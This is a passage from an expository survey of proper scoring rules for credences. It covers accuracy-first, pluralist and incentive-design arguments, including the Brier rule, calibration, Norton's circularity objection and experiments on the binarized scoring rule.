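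where α and β are positive constants. Murphy's decomposition allows the Brier penalty to be split like this, with α and β both equal to 1. The overconfident model's 0.17, for example, was 0.01 for calibration error plus 0.16 for its corrected credences. Pettigrew proves that if an additive and continuous measure always splits in this way, it is strictly proper.

Levinstein objected that this premise brings in a second source of value, closeness to being calibrated. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard agree. They compare Pettigrew to a medical examiner who wants accurate answers but also wants to discourage guessing, and so rewards two things. Pettigrew replies that calibration is part of how we should pursue accuracy and doesn't compete with it. But someone who cares only about accuracy has no evident reason to pursue it that way.

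Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, offer a weaker premise, which they call the Calibration Test. It applies only to someone who gives the same credence to every statement on a list. If k of the m statements are true, the best credence for her is k/m. Joyce had objected to calibration because calibrated credences can be less accurate than uncalibrated ones, as Bonnie and Clyde illustrate. That objection doesn't affect the Calibration Test, which wouldn't compare Bonnie with Clyde, because Clyde gives different credences to different statements.

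It still implies strict propriety, given additivity and continuity. If someone gives a credence of x to every statement on the list, her average penalty is

(k/m) × (penalty for x if true) + (1 − k/m) × (penalty for x if false).

This is also the expected penalty for x according to someone whose credence is k/m. If x = k/m is the unique best choice in the first case, it is also the unique best choice in the second. Every fraction between 0 and 1 is the share of truths on some possible list, and continuity extends the result to the irrational numbers between 0 and 1.

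This proof doesn't involve decisions, or even a person's expectations. Williams and Pettigrew also answer the charge that they appeal to two values. They start from calibration alone and derive the value of accuracy from it. Alternatively, they suggest, we can see calibration as a more general kind of accuracy, since someone who treats every statement separately is calibrated only if she gives credence 1 to the truths and 0 to the falsehoods.

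The Calibration Test may not persuade someone who prefers absolute distance. Suppose two of three statements are true. A credence of 2/3 in each has a total absolute distance of 4/3 from the truth, while a credence of 1 in each has a total of 1. If she cares only about total distance, she will say that Ramsey was wrong about the toadstools.

### The argument from order

Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia (2010) start with how far apart people's opinions are. Suppose one person has credences of 0.3 and 0.6 in two events. This table compares her with two other people.

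| The other person's credences | Absolute distance from (0.3, 0.6) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The person with 0.6 and 0.9 agrees with her that the second event is more likely, while the person with 0.9 and 0.6 thinks the opposite. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia find it natural to count the second person's opinions as further from hers, but absolute distance doesn't reflect this difference. They also assume that the penalty is the sum of a function of each gap between credence and truth value, and that the same function measures the distance between any two people's credences. Together with a more precise condition about order, these assumptions leave only the Brier rule.

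That is already more than most accuracy-first philosophers want, because it excludes the logarithmic and spherical rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions why differences between credences should matter rather than, for example, their ratios.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard attack the intuition behind D'Agostino and Sinigaglia's argument. Suppose one weather channel gives three true statements credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather watch the second channel, but the first has the lower Brier penalty, 0.77 against 0.81. They suggest that people who share the intuition may simply dislike large errors, and would rather be moderately wrong twice than badly wrong once. If so, D'Agostino and Sinigaglia's argument depends on a preference about how to be accurate. It seems the weakest of the three arguments, since it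 rests on a judgement about two people's disagreement when the question is how close either of them is to the truth.

### From propriety to strict propriety

Joyce's definition of modesty leaves another gap. A modest person expects some other credences to do better than hers, so a ban on modesty doesn't exclude ties, where she expects other credences to do exactly as well as hers. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein (2021), in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, argue that ruling out ties takes no separate argument, because any rule that is proper, additive and strictly truth-directed is also strictly proper.

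The reason is easiest to see for a single statement. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is a straight line when plotted against the answerer's real credence. Suppose that a rule is proper, but that someone with a credence of 0.7 would do equally well by reporting 0.9. Now compare the line for a report of 0.8 with the line for a report of 0.9:

- At a real credence of 0.7, no report beats honesty and 0.9 ties with it, so the line for 0.8 can't be below the line for 0.9.
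- At a real credence of 0.9, the honest report is 0.9, so again the line for 0.8 can't be below.
- At a real credence of 0.8, the honest report is 0.8, so the line for 0.8 can't be above.

Two straight lines can satisfy all three conditions only if they are the same line. Reports of 0.8 and 0.9 would then have the same penalty if the statement is true. But a strictly truth-directed rule would give 0.9 a lower penalty in that case, because it is closer to the truth. The supposed tie is therefore impossible, and the same reasoning works for any other pair of numbers.

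The zero-one rule allows ties because it isn't strictly truth-directed. It gives credences of 0.7 and 0.9 the same penalty, whether the statement is true or false. A pragmatist's rule also ties two credences when no decision threshold that someone might face lies between them. Pragmatists can break the tie only by supposing that someone might face a threshold there. Accuracy-first philosophers have an advantage on questions without stakes, because they can say that if a statement is true, 0.9 is closer to the truth than 0.7 whether or not anyone will act on it.

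Additivity is more controversial. Pruss (2022), in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety*, constructs a rule that satisfies the other two conditions but gives some incoherent credences the same score as coherent ones. It takes a person's credences in heads and tails, finds the nearest pair that adds up to 1, and applies the Brier penalty for that pair. Someone with 0.8 in heads and 0.4 in tails gets the same penalty as someone with 0.7 and 0.3. Moving either credence towards the truth still improves the score. Pruss doesn't find additivity very plausible, and so thinks the theorem does little to support coherence.

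His example matters less for grading a single answer of "70%", because it involves ties between a coherent and an incoherent pair of credences, while the argument about straight lines requires only one credence and a scoring rule.

### Can facts about value alone supply propriety?

The theorem still assumes propriety, which absolute distance lacks. In *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory*, Pérez Carballo (2022) considers whether propriety could follow from facts about epistemic value alone, that is, about which credences are better than others as credences. Joyce's argument wouldn't qualify, because it relies on claims about which credences are rational. Pérez Carballo regards Pettigrew's calibration argument as perhaps the most sophisticated attempt, but suspects that its assumptions are more controversial than Pettigrew thinks.

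He then grants propriety for the sake of argument and raises a further problem. If we evaluate someone's credences by comparing them with others she could have had, we should also compare them with having fewer opinions. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 that the number of trees is even and 0.3 that it is odd. Her expected total Brier penalty is 0.42. If she had no opinion about whether the number is odd or even, her penalty would be zero, so she would expect to do better without one.

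We could avoid this result by giving her a bonus for each opinion. For the Brier rule, Pérez Carballo shows that the bonus must be at least 1/2. Any credence above 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29) in a true statement would then be better than no opinion, and he sees nothing about epistemic value that explains why this number is special. The more natural principle that any opinion about a truth is at least as good as none would imply that someone who is almost certain that burning wood releases phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, is no worse off than someone who has never heard of it.

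This argument assumes that the value of a set of credences depends on the values of the individual credences, and that some version of the Brier rule is acceptable. It matters mainly for deciding which opinions to have, since a grader who has already chosen the question can ignore the option of having no opinion. But even on a fixed question we need some reason to reject absolute distance, so the doubt about propriety remains.

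### Accuracy as true guesses

The philosopher Sophie Horowitz tries to do without numerical distances from the truth. Horowitz (2026) holds that credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses, a view she develops in *Guesswork*, a forthcoming book of which she has circulated two chapters. A guess is a forced choice between two statements, made solely to choose a true one. Someone's credences license guessing whichever statement she thinks more likely. The guess counts for or against her only if exactly one of the two is true.

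Joyce argued that credences are more like estimates than guesses, because a near miss counts for something in an estimate but not in a guess. If it is raining, people with credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain will both guess correctly when asked whether it is raining, even though 0.8 seems more accurate. Horowitz responds by considering many questions. In one of her examples, Susan has a credence of 0.8 in a true statement P, and Matthew has a credence of 0.6. Each must guess either P or that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads will land heads. Susan guesses P and is right, while Matthew guesses heads and will be wrong 30% of the time.

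This choice has the same structure as a threshold decision. Suppose the coin lands heads with chance q, and someone with credence x in P guesses P if x is above q.

| Guess | Chance of being right if P is true | Chance of being right if P is false |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| The coin lands heads | q | q |

If P is true, choosing the coin lowers her chance of being right by 1 − q. If P is false, choosing P lowers it by q. These are the same penalties as in Alice's umbrella decision at a threshold of q, but measured in the chance of a true guess instead of her comfort. The same choice can be posed about a forest, between guessing that the number of trees is even and guessing that the coin will land heads. Nobody needs to care about the answer for any reason other than getting it right.

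With a single coin, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. If q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average penalties are (1 − x)²/2 when P is true and x²/2 when it is false, which is half the Brier penalty. Horowitz reports that Gabrielle Kerbel has used such choices to construct a strictly proper rule for guessing, although she describes Kerbel's work as preliminary.

### Lucky Matthew

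The coin game assumes that both players match their credences in heads to the known chance. Horowitz imagines a Lucky Matthew who doesn't. His credence in P is still 0.6, but his credence in heads happens to be 0.7 whenever the coin will land heads and 0.5 whenever it will land tails. He always guesses correctly, so the game can't show that he is less accurate than Susan.

Adding more coins doesn't solve the problem, because a Very Lucky Matthew might give every truth a higher credence than every falsehood without being certain of anything. His guesses would then be as good as those of someone who knew everything. A similar problem arises for people with few opinions. If Tim and Jim have credences only about rain, and Tim's is 0.8 while Jim's is 0.6, they face only one question and give the same answer.

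Kerbel responds that a higher credence in a truth is safer, since it takes more misleading evidence to turn a correct guess into a wrong one. This safety doesn't help Tim if he will never get more evidence, or Very Lucky Matthew if his luck holds. Horowitz prefers to compare the numbers 0.8 and 0.6 apart from any particular person. If we pair each with every possible credence in some false statement, 0.8 never licenses fewer true guesses than 0.6, and it licenses more when the credence in the falsehood is between the two. This result is weaker than the principle that moving anyone's credence towards the truth makes her more accurate. Accuracy-first philosophers usually take that principle for granted, and Horowitz gives it up.

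### Horowitz's case for strict immodesty

Horowitz thinks a rational person should regard her own credences as uniquely best for accuracy. She borrows an analogy from Lewis, who imagined a consumer magazine that reviews other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends a rival whose toaster ratings conflict with its own, its advice is inconsistent, so we can't trust it.

This analogy doesn't rule out a tie, so Horowitz adds another argument. If someone thought two credences were equally accurate, she would have no reason not to switch back and forth between them. Ties between practical acts are harmless, because there may be no option between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. But there are always credences between any two, and Horowitz thinks one of these should then look more accurate than either. A pragmatist might accept the tie if all of these credences would lead to the same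 acts.

She adapts Gibbard's argument about bets to show that guessing supports strict immodesty. In her version, you will take an exam with a single forced-choice question, which you don't know in advance. You can choose any credences to answer it with, and you care only about answering truly. If your credence in rain is 0.8 but you bring 0.6, you might have to choose between guessing that it is raining and guessing that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads will land heads. You would guess heads, although you now think rain is more likely. Only your own credences are sure to give the answer you now think most likely to be true, whatever the question is.

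This works only if your opinions include a statement at every level of credence. Otherwise, two different credences might never lead to different guesses, as with Tim and Jim. Horowitz admits that this assumption is strong, but suggests that rationality might require it, because a rational person should allow that a factory could make coins with any bias, and should match her credences to the coins' chances.

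The coins' known chances matter. Horowitz also considers a credence of 0.8 in P among an arbitrary set of other opinions, where the alternative is a statement with the opposite truth value to P and the credence in it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in P is 0.8 expects to guess correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she raised her credence to 0.9, the probability would be 0.74 (Horowitz has 0.73, an arithmetic slip), and with a credence of 1 it would be 0.80. This is the absolute-distance measure again, because for a credence of x the chance of a true guess is x if P is true and 1 − x if P is false. She expects to do better by exaggerating because a higher credence in the alternative no longer means that it is more likely to be true, as it did with the coins.

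Guessing therefore yields a strictly proper rule only with an assumption about how rational credences relate to chances, much as Joyce's argument does. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard could object that this again brings in rationality as well as truth. Horowitz would not regard that as a defect. To believe something is to regard it as true, and she thinks that to have a credence is to take a similar stand on accuracy, so a measure that leads rational people to prefer credences other than their own doesn't measure accuracy. Someone who thinks accuracy is simply closeness to the truth can still reject this test.

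## The pluralist view: accuracy alone does not fix the rule

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard agree that a credence of 0.8 in a true statement is more accurate than a credence of 0.7. They doubt that accuracy alone determines how to turn such facts into scores. On their view, we choose a scoring system for what it rewards, and many systems reward accuracy. They find that Joyce and Pettigrew each bring in a value besides accuracy, and that the pragmatist argument fails when nothing is at stake. They conclude that strictly proper rules have legitimate rivals if accuracy is the only thing worth rewarding.

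### How examiners mark

They use an exam as their model. Sophie takes a geography test with three multiple-choice questions. She gets the capital of Belgium right and the capital of Canada wrong, and leaves the last question blank. If a right answer earns one mark and anything else earns nothing, she scores 1 out of 3. If a wrong answer instead loses a mark, she scores 0.

The two schemes treat guessing differently. A student who picks at random among three options expects to gain a third of a mark under the lenient scheme, so she should never leave a blank. Under the harsher scheme she expects to lose a third of a mark, and should answer only if her credence in her best answer is above 1/2. Some examiners also ask students how sure they are. A student who says she is extremely confident might gain 2 marks if she is right and lose 5 if she is wrong, so she can expect to do better than leaving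 a blank only if her credence is above 5/7. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest that the harsher scheme suits medical training, since future doctors shouldn't learn that a wrong answer is no worse than no answer.

The exam analogy supports less than they need. Each scheme offers the student a choice between acts, so the construction in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* turns it into a proper rule. The harsher scheme works like Alice's umbrella decision, with a threshold of 1/2 instead of 2/5. Exams are therefore a good precedent for merely proper rules, but not for rules that reward people for departing from their own credences.

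### Errors raised to other powers

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also propose two rules of that more radical kind. The Brier rule squares the error, while their "liberal" rule raises it to the power 3/2 and their "conservative" rule cubes it. All three are truth-directed, as is absolute distance.

All four rules rank credences in a single true statement in the same order, and differ only in how much each step is worth:

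| Rule | Improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 | Improvement from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Power 3/2 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| Brier | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Cubic | 0.061 | 0.001 |

Under the cubic rule, raising a credence in a truth from 0.9 to 1 barely improves the score, so it isn't worth risking a large error. Under the 3/2 rule, the same change improves the score about a third as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes extreme credences more attractive.

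To see how bold or cautious the best report is, suppose the penalty is the error raised to a power n greater than 1. Someone with credence p who reports x expects a penalty of

p(1 − x)ⁿ + (1 − p)xⁿ.

At the minimum, the slope with respect to x is zero:

(1 − p)xⁿ⁻¹ = p(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹.

Rearranging gives

x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n − 1)).

The left side is the odds of the report, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of the real credence. So the best report has the odds of the real credence raised to the power 1/(n − 1). That power is 1 for the Brier rule, so the best report is the real credence. It is 2 for the 3/2 rule and 1/2 for the cubic rule. For example, a credence of 0.7 has odds of 7/3. Under the 3/2 rule, the best report has odds of (7/3)² = 49/9, which is a credence of about 0.84. Under the cubic rule, it has odds of √(7/3) ≈ 1.53, or a credence of about 0.60.

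| Real credence | Best report, power 3/2 | Best report, Brier | Best report, cubic | Best report, absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard don't see this as a defect. They suggest that perhaps preachers and stockbrokers may be bold in what they believe and doctors and engineers cautious, and that we could score each group accordingly.

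A natural accuracy-first reply uses known chances, as Joyce did. Two forecasters predict many tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, one with a credence of 0.7 in heads each time and the other with 0.6. Under the cubic rule, their average penalties will be about 0.122 and 0.110, so the forecaster who is wrong about the coin scores better, which is strange for a measure of accuracy. A pluralist can answer that the rule also rewards caution, and that every choice of rule, including the Brier rule, serves some aim besides accuracy.

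In *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019) raise a doubt that affects both sides. Expected penalties make sense only if the sizes of the differences between penalties mean something, and the ordinary idea of closeness to the truth doesn't supply sizes. We might say that one person's view is closer to the truth than another's, but hardly that it is two and a half times closer. Decision theorists get such sizes from people's preferences between lotteries. For example, they measure how much more someone likes oranges than apples by the risk of getting nothing that she will accept for a better chance of an orange. Accuracy-first philosophers want epistemic value to be independent of anyone's preferences, so they can't simply borrow this method. If Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler are right, closeness to the truth gives us only the order that the four rules share, which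 doesn't favour squaring over cubing.

### Recovering the credence

A grader can sometimes work out an answerer's credence from a report made under an improper rule. Suppose the grader knows that the answerer faced the cubic rule and chose the best report. If the report is 0.75, its odds are 3, and squaring them gives the odds of the answerer's credence, which are 9, so the credence was 0.9. The same reasoning works for every power above 1, because different credences always have different best reports. It fails for absolute distance, where credences of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to a report of 1, so the grader can't tell which one the answerer had.

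The grader can also do the distorting herself. She asks for a credence, works out the best report for someone who holds it, and applies the cubic rule to that report. Someone whose credence is 0.7 then gets the penalty for 0.60 by saying 0.7, and has no reason to say anything else. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) studies this method in general and proves that, for forecasts of quantities and under mild conditions, it makes a power rule strictly proper whenever the power is above 1. Absolute distance, where the power is 1, becomes the zero-one rule, which is proper but not strictly proper.

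After this conversion, the preference for boldness or caution is expressed as a weight function over decision thresholds. The converted 3/2 rule weights a threshold of 0.1 about a tenth as heavily as a threshold of 0.5. The converted cubic rule weights 0.1 about 2.6 times as heavily as 0.5. So a pluralist who only wants different rules for brokers and engineers could use them and keep strict propriety.

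Without the conversion, an invertible but improper rule causes several problems. The most obvious is that readers who see "84%" without knowing about the 3/2 rule will think the answerer is more confident than she is. With more than two possibilities, the numbers also stop adding up to 1. Someone who gives each face of a fair die a credence of 1/6 should report about 0.31 for each under the cubic rule, for a total of 1.85, and about 0.04 for each under the 3/2 rule, for a total of 0.23.

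Rounding can destroy information that the formula preserves. If answers must be whole percentages, everyone with a credence above about 0.93 should report 100% under the 3/2 rule, so the grader can't distinguish a credence of 0.94 from one of 0.999.

The grader must also know that the answerer chose her report to maximize her expected score. Suppose someone whose credence is 0.7 ignores the 3/2 rule and reports 0.7. A grader who assumes that she optimized will conclude that her credence is 0.60. Under a strictly proper rule, she would report 0.7 whether she was stating her credence or optimizing her score, so the grader doesn't need to know which she did. This advantage matters most when the answerer gains nothing from a good score, since she then has little reason to work out the best report.

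Inversion also doesn't help if the aim is to measure accuracy. A grader who already knows both coin forecasters' credences has nothing to decode, and the cubic rule still gives a better score to the one who is wrong about the coin.

### Norton's nearby exponents

In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, the philosopher John Norton (2017) makes a similar point against the accuracy-first argument that credences ought to be coherent. He argues that the argument's defenders choose scoring rules that already favour probabilities.

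Take Levinstein's urn of three coloured balls again, and suppose someone gives the same credence x to each colour. If the penalty is the error raised to the power n, then whichever ball comes out, her total is

(1 − x)ⁿ + 2xⁿ.

When n = 2, the total is lowest at x = 1/3, and the three credences add up to 1. The lowest total is at about x = 0.3349 when n = 2.01 and about x = 0.3318 when n = 1.99, so the credences add up to about 1.005 and 0.995 respectively. Under either of these two rules, someone with a coherent credence of 1/3 in each colour is certain to score worse than someone with the slightly incoherent credences that give the lowest total.

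Such small changes in the exponent have small effects, but larger changes can have enormous ones. In one of Norton's examples, with 28 possible outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best equal credence is 1/4 in each outcome, so the credences add up to 7. (With only two outcomes, the best equal credence is 1/2 for any exponent above 1, so the problem doesn't arise in this way.) Norton concludes that which credences are best depends almost entirely on the choice of rule and very little on accuracy alone.

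The logarithmic and spherical rules also favour coherence, so the exponent 2 isn't special in itself. A rule that penalizes a credence x in a falsehood by x³ can be strictly proper, but only if the penalty for x in a truth is x³ − 1.5x² + 0.5, plus any constant. The more natural-looking (1 − x)³ doesn't work because, as with absolute distance, the penalties for truths and falsehoods don't match. Norton takes this as a sign that strictly proper rules are rare among the formulas that reward accuracy.

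He has no objection to strictly proper rules in weather forecasting or in eliciting opinions, where everyone already assumes that credences are probabilities. His argument matters to anyone who hopes to justify that assumption by appeal to accuracy, but a grader who already assumes that a model's 70% is a probability can ignore it.

Joyce's defence was that a rule shouldn't make people distrust credences that match known chances. Norton compares this seemingly harmless requirement to reserving places in a lifeboat for the first-class passengers, who then fill the boat. A rule that accommodates every coherent set of credences in this way excludes all incoherent ones. Norton also rejects Joyce's complaint that someone with a credence of zero in every outcome is illogical. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief, a rival to probability theory, zero can represent ignorance instead of certainty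 that something is false.

Norton expects circularity in general because the premises of a proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion. That is true of every valid deductive argument, so it can't be what is wrong with this one. The premises do need support of their own, and the Calibration Test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as an improvement on Pettigrew's earlier argument, is a better candidate than the conditions Norton examined. Exactly one of the three statements about the ball is true, so the test requires 1/3 to be the best shared credence, which rules out 1.99 and 2.01 without any reference to coherence. Norton could reply that shares of truths add up as probabilities do, so a test based on them is bound to favour probabilities. That is true, but it is a fact about the urn that one statement in three is true, and accepting it requires no prior commitment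 to probabilities.

### Someone whose credences are not probabilities

Norton thought that Joyce's appeal to immodesty could not be stated for incoherent credences, because an average whose weights don't add up to 1 isn't an expectation. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss (2023) supplies a substitute for the expectation and uses it to sharpen Norton's objection.

The method starts with the worst possible payoff, then adds each increase to the next-highest payoff, multiplied by the person's credence that they will get at least that higher payoff. Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, but is certain that the coin will land one way or the other. An option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails is worth 3 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2 to him. If a bookmaker offers him 40 cents in return for a dollar however the coin lands, he values the whole deal at a loss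 of 60 cents and refuses. Because he evaluates whole packages of bets this way, he avoids Dutch books even though his credences are incoherent.

Suppose he hears the argument for propriety, that rationally permissible credences should never lead someone to expect other credences to be more accurate. He may find it convincing, but he thinks his own credences are permissible, so he will apply the principle to them too. The Brier rule violates it, because a credence of 0.5 in each outcome would guarantee him a lower penalty, and the smaller certain loss is better on any sensible way of valuing options. The same conflict arises under every rule on which each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is sure to score better, and the accuracy-first argument depends on such a rule.

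Pruss describes three ways for such a person to respond:

- He can reject one of the other conditions on scoring rules, most likely strict propriety.
- He can accept all of the conditions and conclude that no good scoring rule exists where incoherent credences are an option.
- He can deny that every coherent set of credences is permissible. For example, he might think it irrational to give a probability of zero to something possible. The usual argument for propriety then no longer covers all coherent credences.

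Under the first response, Joshua can still measure accuracy. Pruss proves that any bounded proper rule for coherent credences can be extended to incoherent ones so that, using this method, people like Joshua never expect other credences to score better than their own.

Joshua's position is consistent, but it gives the rest of us no reason to adopt his credences. Pruss grants that the accuracy argument may still have significant force for someone who is confident that all coherent credences are permissible but undecided about incoherent ones. If she also finds strict propriety and continuity plausible for whatever credences are permissible, she has a reason to exclude the incoherent ones.

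## The incentive-design view: the score itself is the stake

Norton's objections don't affect the main use of strictly proper rules in statistics and economics, which is to pay people for honest reports. Suppose a researcher offers a forecaster $1 minus her Brier penalty for a credence that the number of trees in a forest is even. The answer still has no practical use, but the forecaster now has money at stake. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 and less for reporting any other number. A developer who trains a language model on its score creates a similar stake.

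On this view, strict propriety needs no theory of what makes a credence good. But it makes honest reporting the best strategy only for someone who cares about nothing except her expected score, understands how to maximize it, and can't influence the answer. Strict propriety also gives her no particular reason to think hard before she reports.

### Curves and tangents

Strictly proper rules have a simple geometry, which is easiest to describe with rewards instead of penalties. Let G(p) be the reward that someone with credence p expects from an honest report. If the reward is minus the Brier penalty, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that equals 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and −0.25 at p = 0.5.

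For a fixed report, the expected reward plotted against credence is a straight line, as in Campbell-Moore and Levinstein's argument about ties. For a report of 0.7, the line runs from −0.49 at a credence of 0, the reward if the statement is false, to −0.09 at a credence of 1, the reward if it is true. The line touches the curve for honest reporting at 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else, so anyone with a different credence expects a lower reward from reporting 0.7 than from reporting honestly. The gap between the curve and the line is (p − 0.7)², the expected loss from misreporting.

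Every strictly proper rule works like this. In the version that Gneiting and Raftery give for yes-or-no questions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when its rewards for a report of x are

reward if true = G(x) + (1 − x)G′(x)

reward if false = G(x) − xG′(x),

where G is strictly convex, which means that it bends upwards and has no straight stretches. (They set aside some rules with infinite rewards.) G′(x) is the slope of the curve at x, so the formulas give the heights of the two ends of the tangent. For the Brier rule, G′(x) = 2x − 1, and the formulas become

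−x(1 − x) + (1 − x)(2x − 1) = −(1 − x)²

−x(1 − x) − x(2x − 1) = −x².

The computer scientist John McCarthy published a characterization of this kind in 1956 for questions with finitely many answers. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended it to continuous quantities. The same year, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a version he called "figurative", which Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous.

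The theorem also shows what goes wrong with other rules. The curve for the zero-one rule is a V, and a line along one arm of the V touches it at many credences, which is why reports tie. Absolute distance has a suitable curve, −2p(1 − p), but its lines cut across the curve instead of touching it. A report of 0.7 gets −0.7 if the statement is false and −0.3 if it is true, while the tangent at 0.7 would give −0.98 and −0.18 instead. Replacing each line with the tangent turns absolute distance into the Brier rule with its rewards doubled.

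The curvature of G is the same function as the pragmatists' weight m(q), but someone designing a payment can choose it without thinking about decisions. She can instead ask at which credences she most wants to discourage small misreports.

### How much honesty pays

Multiplying a strictly proper rule by any positive number leaves it strictly proper, since the best report stays the same, but it also multiplies the expected loss from misreporting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports 0.8 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.22 instead of 0.21. If a researcher pays $1 minus the penalty, the exaggeration costs one cent on average, and if she pays a hundredth of that, a hundredth of a cent.

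This matters when the answerer also wants something else. Suppose the consultant who privately thinks 70% gets $1 minus her Brier penalty, but each extra percentage point of confidence is worth half a cent to her because clients like it. Apart from a constant, she expects

0.5x − (x − 0.7)²

dollars from reporting x, which is highest at x = 0.95. If the payment is ten times as large, her best report is 0.725. The rule is strictly proper in both cases, but only the larger payment gets a report close to her real credence.

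### Paying for effort

The forecaster can also be honest about a credence she formed in two seconds. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study how well different rules encourage her to form a more precise one. Their expert must state a probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip.

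Before any flips, her credence in heads is 1/2. One flip moves it to 2/3 or 1/3. If she gets $1 minus the Brier penalty, the first flip raises her expected payment by 2.8 cents and the second by 1.4 cents. If each flip costs 2 cents, she will flip once and stop, so her report will be honest but not very informative.

When flips are cheap, the number she makes is approximately

√(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)),

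where p is the coin's bias, c is the cost of a flip and G″ is the curvature of G. For a fair coin and the $1 Brier payment, this comes to 50 flips at a hundredth of a cent each. Doubling the number of flips takes four times the payment. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips, halving the error takes sixteen times the payment.

The shape of the rule matters too, although less. Neyman and colleagues scale the rules so that an expert who knew the bias would earn the same on average under each, and one who always said 1/2 would earn nothing. When flips are cheap, the average error is about 3% above the lowest achievable under the logarithmic rule, 10% under the Brier rule and 17% under the spherical rule. Making up a 10% difference in error would require paying the expert nearly 50% more. If large errors matter much more than small ones, the Brier rule does better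 than the logarithmic rule.

Capping the payment favours a different kind of rule. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu consider someone who can do a fixed piece of research or skip it. They prove that the best capped rule for yes-or-no questions is a bet on whether the answerer's credence should go up or down from where it started. If the credence started at 1/2, this is the zero-one rule.

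For example, suppose the research would move her credence from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6. If she gets a dollar for being on the right side of 0.5, the research raises her chance of winning from 50% to 60%, so it is worth 10 cents to her. If she gets $1 minus the Brier penalty, it is worth only one cent.

The best rule for effort is therefore merely proper, because it gives reports of 0.6 and 1 the same score. Li and colleagues point out that a slight change makes it strictly proper while losing almost none of the incentive for effort. For example, 99 cents of the reward could depend on the zero-one rule and one cent on the Brier rule. But then someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 would lose only a hundredth of a cent on average, so anyone with even a slight reason to exaggerate would do so. When the maximum reward is fixed, a grader has to trade the incentive for effort against the incentive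 to report precisely.

Going from a credence of 0.5 to certainty is worth 25 cents under the Brier payment and 50 cents under the zero-one payment. Neither amount would get anyone to count the trees in a forest, so the researcher should expect an honest "50%".

### Attitudes to risk

A forecaster who dislikes risk cares about more than her expected payment. Suppose she values money by its square root, so a second dollar is worth less to her than the first. If she gets $1 minus the Brier penalty, her best report is about 0.65 when her credence is 0.7, and about 0.83 when her credence is 0.9. Moving her report towards 0.5 lowers her payment a little if the event happens, but raises it if the event doesn't happen.

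The standard remedy is to pay in chances of winning a prize. A penalty of 0.09 then means a 91% chance of, say, $8. With only one prize, her attitude to intermediate sums no longer matters, and she does best by maximizing her overall chance of winning. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), the rule requires only that the prize be worth the same to her whether the statement is true or false. This condition might fail if the statement is that her house will burn down, since she would need the money more if it did.

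A forecaster also has to combine two probabilities, one for the statement and one for the lottery. Economists disagree about how well people do this.

### When people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the chance that it would pick the red one, such as 8 in 10. They then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. They had no other evidence at this stage, so an honest answer repeated the chance they already knew. The prize was $8.

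For a student who knows that the chance of red is 80%, the payments look like this:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting gives the best overall chance of winning, but reporting 0.7 lowers that chance by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. It also raises the chance of winning on blue from 36% to 51%, which someone might want as insurance.

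The experimenters told each group of about 60 students that accurate reports would maximize their chance of winning, but varied how much else each group learned about the payments. The table shows how often students gave a number other than the one they knew to be right, excluding cases where the right number was 50%.

| What the students learned | False reports |
|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report they considered | 52.8% |
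| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of how the lottery worked | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 20.3% |

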